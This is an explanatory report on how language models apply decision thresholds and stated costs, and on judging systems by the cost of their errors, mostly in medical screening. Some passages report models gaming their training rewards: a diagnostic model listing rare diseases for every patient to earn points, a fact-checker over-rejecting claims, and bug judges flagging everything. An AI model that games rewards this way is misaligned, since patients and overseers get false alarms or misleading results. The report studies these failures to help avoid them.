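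Before training, when the models gave short answers, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. The larger models were hardly better. Mentioning payoffs also shifted the stated probability, as the previous section described. Writing out their reasoning reduced contradictions to 5% to 8% of decisions for three models, but the other three still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases.

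Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on coherent responses. Each response repeated the model's own estimate from when no costs were stated (the average of five answers) and gave the action that followed from it. For example, if a model gave a student a 20% chance of dropping out, its training responses offered support at a threshold of 9% and withheld it at 83%, and both stated 20%. One version of the training used short answers, and another also included the calculation.

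To find out whether the models had learned a general rule, the researchers kept five datasets out of training altogether. They also left out two of the eight wordings at a time, sometimes both wordings of one type, so that the models had never seen that payoff structure. The short-answer version improved every model in every comparison, but the two skills carried over differently:

| What was new in the test | Decisions that contradicted the stated probability | Shift in the probability when payoffs appeared |
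|---|---|---|
| The subject area | Within 3 points of familiar areas for five models, and lower than in familiar areas for the sixth | Two to three times as large as in familiar areas |
| The payoff structure | 16% to 43%, well above familiar wordings | At most 2 points larger |

Training with the calculation made the three strongest models almost perfect on familiar wordings, with contradictions in fewer than 2% of cases. However, on payoff structures not seen in training, three models did worse than they had by reasoning without training. A hospital that trains a model this way should include the phrases its staff use in the training data and test the model on phrases it has never seen.

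All five cost pairs appeared in both training and testing, and no cost was more than 10 times the other, so the results don't show whether the models would follow a ratio of 100. Also, for any probability between 17% and 83%, a model can get all four unequal cost pairs right by checking only which error costs more. Testing cases just above and below each threshold would show whether a model does this.

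### Noticing that a cost is missing

In a second task, half of the prompts left out one or both costs. An irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes, replaced each missing cost. For these prompts, the model had to state its probability, say which cost was missing and make no decision. The untrained models were poor at this (see the previous section). Training on short answers raised the share of correctly identified prompts to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the other five models.

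The same training also made the models' decisions more coherent, but when both costs were present, 12% to 27% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Models trained only to decide, with the calculation written out, generally did better. Yamin and colleagues therefore divided the work between two trained copies of each model. The first copy checks the prompt. If a cost is missing, it names that cost and stops. If both costs are present, it passes the case to the second copy, which has learned to write out the calculation.

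This routed system got both steps right on 88% to 99% of prompts for five of the six models. A single copy trained on short answers did so on 78% to 94% of prompts across all six. For the smallest Gemma model, the single copy did slightly better than the routed pair. These prompts either stated a cost clearly or left it out, so they didn't cover vaguer statements a real user might write, such as that missing a case "would be terrible".

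These figures measure coherence rather than accuracy, since the training targets did not include real outcomes. If a model gives a patient a 2% risk when the true risk is 30%, this training teaches it to keep giving 2% and to send the patient home. A team should first check the probabilities against known cases, and train the decision only if they are accurate.

The second copy still contradicted its probability in 2% to 18% of the complete cases it received. Applying the threshold outside the model would avoid these errors. A model could extract the costs from the user's message and leave the arithmetic to software. Reading the message would then be the only step left to train, since the model could still misread it.

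### Confidence targets, and how training can erase them

Related work teaches models when to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess when unsure because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know", so a guess could never score lower.

They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 90% sure. When the penalty is unstated, no imperfect model can be best at every penalty level, because a heavier penalty favors a more cautious model. Stating the penalty makes it possible for one model to be best at all of them.

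This rule treats a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" alike, but detecting a danger usually calls for two penalties. If a false alarm loses $F$ points and a missed case loses $M$, "yes" has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the risk is above $F/(1+F)$, and "no" does when the risk is below $1/(1+M)$. Penalties of about 3.2 and 25 would reproduce the thresholds of 76% and 3.8% that American doctors used for acute coronary syndrome. The experiments below all used a single penalty, so they don't show how well a model would handle two.

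In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on difficult factual questions with stated scoring rules. The models declined more questions as the penalty for a mistake rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, like the models on the hardest exam in the previous section.

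Wu and colleagues tried to train this skill into a small Qwen model by stating a different, randomly chosen target each time. The training failed, as the model declined about as often whatever the target was. They attributed this to the confusion of learning many targets at once.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) finds a simpler explanation in the training method, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and reinforces the answers that score above it. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a group contains only two different scores, the results of that division don't depend on how far apart the two scores were.

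The same flaw would ruin the fracture reward at the start of this section. Take a group of eight answers, four "yes" and four "no":

| X-ray | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Distance from the average | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | +1 | −9 | 5 | 1 |
| No fracture | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A missed fracture counts 10 times as much as a false alarm before the division and the same afterward, so the threshold for reporting a fracture rises from 9% to 50%. A team could write a 10-to-1 reward, use the standard settings and get a model that weighs both errors equally. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) leaves out the division for this reason. It describes a system that decides whether to show an advertisement in a conversation, where an unwanted advertisement should be penalized more than a missed opportunity.

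He and colleagues did the same, but also shrank the rewards at high targets, where the penalty would otherwise grow without limit and outweigh everything else. After this training, their 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a 10% target and about 49% at a 90% target, while the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

An accuracy of 81% is still below a 90% target. On obscure factual questions, even the 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by 37 points on average. Targets went up to only 90% in training and 95% in testing, so the results provide little evidence about ruling out a disease at a risk of 3% or less.

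They also compared their method with RLCR plus an outside threshold. On a score combining accuracy with the number of questions answered, RLCR did better with the smaller model and the new method did better with the larger one. In a test on mathematics problems, however, the RLCR model stated its confidence only in multiples of 10%, which is too coarse for a 3% threshold.

### Training on mirrored pairs

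Few studies seem to have trained a model on pairs of opposite questions, with "yes" as the target for one and "no" for the other. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Yet the earlier remedies the survey describes mostly fix contradictory answers after the model has given them.

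The nearest training studies differ in one way or another:

- Yoon and colleagues trained on questions with and without a negation, but most of these ask for a name. They kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data, which prevents a model from scoring well by remembering the other half of a pair.
- *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) gave small, older models extra practice with negation. They then beat a larger model by 3.3 to 4.6 points on consistency across edited versions of a text.
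- *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) penalized a model for breaking the logical links between statements, which made its answers both more accurate and more consistent.
- In *Represented but misread* (2026), ordinary supervised training was enough to repair the answers of models that had misread negated statements.

These results make mirrored training look promising, but they don't show that it would remove a bias toward "yes" or "no" when a model judges X-rays or contracts. NegBench's training on negated captions, described earlier, is also only a partial guide to whether it would.

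A model that reports a fracture in every X-ray still answers mirrored pairs consistently, with "yes" to "Is a fracture present?" and "no" to "Is a fracture absent?" The training set therefore also needs twin cases, which are as alike as possible except that only one contains the danger.

| | "Is a fracture present?" | "Is a fracture absent?" |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray with a fracture | Yes | No |
| Similar X-ray without one | No | Yes |

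A model gets exactly half of these questions right if it always answers "yes", always answers "no", always reports a fracture or never reports one. To do better, it has to use both the image and the wording.

### When the model learns to say "yes" to everything

The main danger in training against missed cases is that the model learns to flag everyone. Early in training, before it can tell the cases apart, that may be the best it can do. These are the average scores for the fracture reward if the model gives the same answer every time:

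| Answer | 5% have a fracture | 20% have a fracture | 50% have a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Always "no" | 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 |

When the training set is balanced, a model that ignores the X-ray scores 4.5 points higher by always answering "yes" than by always answering "no". If a more realistic 5% of cases are positive, always answering "no" scores higher.

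Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) report both kinds of collapse in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained two small models to judge short Python programs, half of which contained a bug. On a buggy program, answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because that answer wasn't checked. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail.

The models' behavior depended on how the average payment for trying to prove a bug compared with the sure payment for answering "correct". When the average payment was 0.95 times the sure one, both models reported at most 3% of the bugs after training. At twice the sure payment, they still recognized 79% and 78% of the sound programs, about as many as before training. At three times, they caught 93% and 87% of the bugs but recognized only 45% and 52% of the sound programs. At that last ratio, if 50 of 1,000 programs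 had a bug, the first model would wrongly flag about 520 of the 950 sound ones.

Training on buggy programs alone was worse. One model caught 92% of the bugs after 10 training steps, but after 30 it recognized none of the sound programs. These are single runs, but they show how a team tracking only missed cases could think a broken model was working well.

Bottman and Oblomkov traced the problem to the fact that a training step that makes "buggy" more likely for one program makes it more likely for nearly all programs. Training therefore needs enough sound programs to counteract this effect. In a logic task where training had gone wrong in the other direction, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still separate the two kinds of case, with an area under the curve of 0.92 to 0.99. The model had kept the information but stopped using it in its answers. A team in that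 position may do better to return to an earlier version of the model and change the reward than to look for a more capable model.

The imbalance can be harder to see than a large penalty. The fact-checking model in *SEVA* (2026) wrongly rejected supported claims, with a false positive rate of 35.9% on one benchmark. Its reward had two parts for a rejection (naming the error and suggesting a fix) but only one for an acceptance, so rejecting offered more ways to earn points. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every patient's list of diagnoses because one of them occasionally earned points, so the researchers added a penalty for such behavior. Imbalanced data can also bias a model. When about 90% of the facts in the 2024 study of logical consistency were false, ordinary training produced a model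 that tended to call everything false.

A team can catch this during training with a few checks:

1. Measure missed cases and false alarms separately at every saved version of the model. A rising reward can hide a rising false alarm rate.
2. Compare the reward with the better of the two constant answers. In the 5% column above, a model that earns less than 0.50 is doing worse than one that always says "no".
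3. Run the mirrored-pair test on cases with and without the danger, to tell a pull toward the word "yes" from a habit of reporting danger.
4. If the model is supposed to follow stated costs, run the mirror test from the previous section.
5. Include plenty of cases that experts consider clearly safe.

The last check matters because a high rate of "yes" answers doesn't prove that a model is faulty. At a threshold of 9%, a well-trained model should flag many patients who turn out to be healthy. But it should still clear a patient whose risk is 1%, whereas a model that has learned to flag everyone would flag that patient too.

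## Judging the finished system by what its errors cost

After changing a prompt, a cut-off or the model itself, a team has to check whether the new system is better than the old one. Accuracy, the most common measure, can favor the more harmful system because it counts a wrong yes and a wrong no equally.

### Comparing systems by total cost

System A below is the test from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. System B flags fewer people. As before, 50 of 1,000 people are ill.

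| System | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95 | 90% | 145 |
| B | 25 | 19 | 95.6% | 269 |
| Always "no" | 50 | 0 | 95% | 500 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |

B is the most accurate, but its errors cost nearly twice as much as A's.

A and B tie when $5k + 95 = 25k + 19$, which gives a cost ratio of 3.8. The same calculation for the constant answers shows that always answering "no" has the lowest total cost at ratios below 0.76, B from 0.76 to 3.8, A from 3.8 to 171, and flagging everyone above 171. Accuracy ranks the systems as if the ratio were 1. People who disagree about the ratio may still agree on the system, since A is the best choice at both 5 and 100.

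Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two general conferences, more than half of the papers on yes/no classifiers reported accuracy. At the third, on health, the area under the ROC curve was more common. That measure ignores calibration. In a set of intensive care records, Flores and colleagues found that a mortality score ranked African American patients better than white patients but was badly miscalibrated for them. (The sample was too small to generalize from.)

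Any comparison should include always answering yes and always answering no, because the errors from one of these sometimes cost less than the model's. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three models in *IyawoBench v2.0* on 200 invented patients with fevers, based on records from Nigerian clinics. When the scoring penalized missed emergencies heavily and unnecessary referrals lightly, sending everyone to hospital immediately cost 0.70 units per patient, compared with 0.91 for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half of the patients were emergencies, though, which favors sending everyone.

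Gabriel and Olawuyi report that two other sets of costs each produced a different winner, but one of those results doesn't match their data. In the "balanced" setting, they put Llama 3.3 70B narrowly ahead of Claude, at 1.86 against 1.91. The costs and error counts they print give at least 0.91 for Llama and at most 0.90 for Claude, which reverses the order. Publishing the raw counts lets readers catch such mistakes and try their own costs.

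### Net benefit

A total cost of 145 means little on its own. Vickers and Elkin proposed a more readable figure, called net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts with the ill people a system finds and subtracts the false alarms, converted into the same unit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{ill people flagged}}{N} - \frac{\text{healthy people flagged}}{N}\times\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}}$$

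$N$ is the number of people tested and $p^{*}$ is the threshold for acting. The last fraction equals $1/k$, so when the cost ratio $k$ is 10, ten false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one ill person.

For every 1,000 people, A finds 45 ill people, and subtracting 9.5 for its false alarms leaves a net benefit of 35.5. That makes it as useful as a system that finds 35.5 ill people with no false alarms. B scores 23.1, always answering "no" scores zero, and always answering "yes" scores −45, which is worse than doing nothing. At any given cost ratio and base rate, ranking systems by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by total cost.

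Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer. A second test finds 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Using this test to decide who gets a biopsy is 85% accurate, while biopsying nobody is 90% accurate. But by the formula, the test does better than both biopsying nobody and biopsying everybody if a missed cancer is between 2.25 and 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

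A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Vickers and colleagues stop theirs at 20%, because they think demanding a higher risk before accepting a biopsy would be unreasonable. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%, or a ratio of 9, and should use the test. A doctor with a threshold of 5% should biopsy everyone instead.

### When the costs or the base rate are uncertain

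A hospital may not know its exact cost ratio, and the share of patients who are ill may differ between its clinics. The table below shows the lowest-cost option in several situations, with its cost per 1,000 people in brackets. It assumes that A and B have the same sensitivity and specificity in every situation.

| Cost ratio | 1% are ill | 5% are ill | 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always "no" (30) | B (94) | A (140) |
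| 10 | B (70) | A (145) | A (280) |
| 30 | A (129) | A (245) | A (680) |
| 100 | A (199) | A (595) | Always "yes" (800) |

If the hospital is sure that the ratio is between 30 and 100 and the base rate is between 1% and 5%, it can choose A without knowing either number exactly.

A single score is more convenient for comparing many systems. The two 2025 papers by Flores and colleagues each average over one of the uncertain numbers. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* fixes the cost ratio and averages net benefit over a range of base rates, adjusting the model's probabilities to each one. The base rates are spaced evenly on a log-odds scale, so the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 gets about as much weight as the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Averaging over costs as well is possible, but Flores and colleagues consider the resulting formulas opaque and slow to compute.

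The other paper fixes the base rate and averages over a range of thresholds. Its method raises any probability below the range to the lower end and reduces any above it to the upper end, then calculates a Brier score. If every plausible threshold is between 1.66% and 3%, risks of 40% and 90% lead to the same decision, so both are scored as 3%.

Doctors have used those thresholds for offering tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, and they correspond to cost ratios of about 59 and 32. Flores and colleagues compared four models for predicting the disease. The one tuned to a 2% threshold had by far the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others), so a team using that score would have rejected it. Within the relevant range, however, its score was 18% better than theirs, which made it the best model for this decision.

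An average can still hide a poor result at one end of the range, so a table like the one above is safer for choosing between two or three systems.

### A better model or only a different cut-off

A and B might be the same model at two cut-offs. B flags 44 people, of whom 25 (57%) are ill. A flags 96 more, of whom 20 (21%) are ill. Loosening a cut-off usually has this effect, because it adds less obvious cases. B might therefore match A if its developer loosened its cut-off. A fair comparison uses each system's best cut-off for the chosen cost ratio.

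A better model can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them find suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI-supported results are better however missed cancers are weighed against false alarms.

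Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. But cancers diagnosed between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, which could be chance, so the rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening. Some of these might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calls for randomized evidence from a second AI system and a second health system.

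British results are harder to classify. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms and compared it with the first radiologist to read each one. The AI had higher sensitivity (54.1% against 43.7%) but slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Per 1,000 women, it found about 1.8 more cancers and raised 8.8 more false alarms, so using it in place of the first radiologist is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. About 17% of the AI's additional flags were right, compared with 14% of all the radiologist's flags. Flags added by a looser cut-off should be right less often than the original ones, so the AI was probably doing more than applying a looser cut-off.

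Moving the cut-off sometimes achieves little. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, a more cautious cut-off caught some of the missed cases of diabetic eye disease with little extra work. For age-related macular degeneration, it caught few of the missed cases, even though doctors had far more images to review. When moving the cut-off helps this little, a team needs a better model or a second kind of check.

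### How many dangerous cases a test needs

The miss rate is usually less certain than the false-alarm rate, because dangerous cases are rare. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have not yet seen. If something has not happened in $n$ cases, its true rate could still be as high as $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. A system that misses none of 60 dangerous cases could therefore have a miss rate as high as about 5%.

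| Dangerous cases tested, none missed | The miss rate could still be | People needed to find that many cases if 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 80 |
| 60 | 5% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20,000 |

The first row applies to triage tests with only four emergencies, however many variants of each emergency they include. It uses the exact calculation because the rule is for more than 30 cases.

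A single miss in 60 dangerous cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 5% to about 8%. A team needs 93 dangerous cases to allow one miss and still show that the rate is below 5%.

These differences can outweigh everything the team knows about false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, a 5% miss rate means 2.5 missed patients. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, those misses count as much as 250 false alarms.

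Collecting dangerous cases deliberately is more efficient than waiting for them to turn up. The team must then recalculate the total cost of errors with the real base rate, because a test set in which half the cases are dangerous makes cautious systems look better than they are.

Vickers and colleagues argue that uncertainty shouldn't affect a choice between two available options. If one bus has averaged 30 minutes and another 35, a commuter should take the first even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is sound advice for choosing between two options now. But a hospital that can postpone the decision and test more cases has a third option, and Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help to show whether more research is needed.

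### Rechecking the "no" answers

After release, people discover false alarms much sooner than misses. When a system flags a healthy patient, a doctor investigates and finds nothing. When it clears an ill patient, often nobody looks again until the illness gets worse. A team that counts only the errors it hears about will therefore count mostly false alarms. The team may then raise the cut-off for flagging patients, which causes more misses that it doesn't see.

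Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from flagged cases alone can't put any useful limit on the number of misses. So even if reviewers check the flagged cases more carefully, someone also has to sample the "no" answers.

Suppose a hospital uses system A on 10,000 patients. It flags 1,400, of whom 450 are ill, and returns "no" for the other 8,600. The hospital rechecks 1,000 of the "no" answers at random and finds 6 ill patients. That suggests about 52 ill patients among all 8,600, so the miss rate is about 52 out of 502, or 10%. With only 6 cases found, the true rate could be from about 4% to 20%.

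Only 0.6% of the "no" answers were wrong, which sounds excellent, but one in ten ill patients got one. Reports should give both figures.

A Mayo Clinic laboratory already does this kind of check on its AI-assisted test for leukemia cells that remain after treatment, in which a technologist reviews each AI result. Seheult, Otteson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*, describe how senior staff recheck a random 84 of about 444 negative results every six months. If no more than one is wrong, the laboratory can be 95% confident that at least 95% of its negatives are right. The first check found one error, which was enough to point to a weakness. The leukemia cells lacked a marker called CD5, as did those in 5 of the 13 positive cases that the AI had missed and the technologist had caught.

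About half of that laboratory's samples are positive, so the 95% target is hard to meet. If only 5% were positive, a system could meet it by always answering "no".

Chest X-rays could soon need similar checks. British rules currently forbid AI from reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that allowing this would make the usual audits of disagreements between readers impossible. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. They doubt that reports of harm would be enough, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

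A hospital may also want to recheck borderline cases, where misses are more likely. It should keep the random sample too, because borderline cases alone can't show the overall miss rate. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), a study of basketball refereeing, notes that a random audit alongside a targeted one gives unbiased estimates.

The person rechecking should not know what the system said. Sánchez reviews small studies in which readers did much worse when the AI had missed a cancer. Mixing in some flagged cases also helps, since a reader given only cases the system had marked "no" would expect to find nothing.

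*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of U.S. hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024.

### When staff start ignoring the alarms

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore true ones (alarm fatigue). There seems to be little direct evidence of how large this effect is for AI systems like these. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software for reading prostate biopsies, lists alert fatigue among the things to monitor but does not measure it. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a finding that people flag more images when more of the images are abnormal. This suggests that readers adjust to how often they expect to find something, but it supports alarm fatigue only indirectly.

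Even a moderate effect could change which system is best. Suppose staff ignore a fifth of A's 140 flags at random. They would overlook 9 of the 45 ill people A found, so 14 would go untreated instead of 5, but they would also skip 19 unnecessary investigations. At a cost ratio of 10, the total cost would rise from 145 to 216. If staff ignored more than about 35% of A's flags but acted on all of B's, B would become the better system.

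Alarm fatigue also changes the cost ratio. Spreading the extra 71 units over A's 95 false alarms raises the average cost of each from 1 to about 1.75. A miss is then only about 6 times as costly as a false alarm, and the threshold for flagging someone rises from 9% to about 15%. The hospital can check for alarm fatigue by recording how often staff act on flags and how many of the ignored flags were right.

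### A one-page report

The example below is for the invented fracture detector from the section on mirrored questions. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | "Is a fracture present?" | "Is a fracture absent?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures missed, out of 200 | 60, or 30% (24–37%) | 20, or 10% (7–15%) |
| False alarms, out of 1,000 healthy bones | 100, or 10% (8–12%) | 300, or 30% (27–33%) |
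| Default trade-off | Cost ratio of 3 | Cost ratio of 5.7 |
| Expected errors per 1,000 patients, 50 with a fracture | 15 missed, 95 false alarms | 5 missed, 285 false alarms |
| Cheaper than flagging nobody or everybody | Ratios from 2.7 to 57 | Ratios from 6.3 to 133 |
| Cheaper than the other wording as well | Ratios from 2.7 to 19 | Ratios from 19 to 133 |

| Also report | Example |
|---|---|
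| System tested | Model version, full prompt, answer format, cut-off and date |
| Contradictory answers | 24% of mirrored pairs |
| Chosen cost ratio | 30, set by the emergency department with patient representatives |
| Resulting choice | "Is a fracture absent?", at 435 units per 1,000 patients against 545 for the other wording |
| Base rate | 5% in this emergency department; recalculate before using the system elsewhere |
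| Not tested | Children, and X-rays from portable machines |
| Checks after release | A radiologist rereads 300 random cleared X-rays every three months, mixed with flagged ones |
| Response to flags | Share that staff acted on, and number of ignored flags that were right |
| When to test again | Any change to the model, prompt, scanner or mix of patients |
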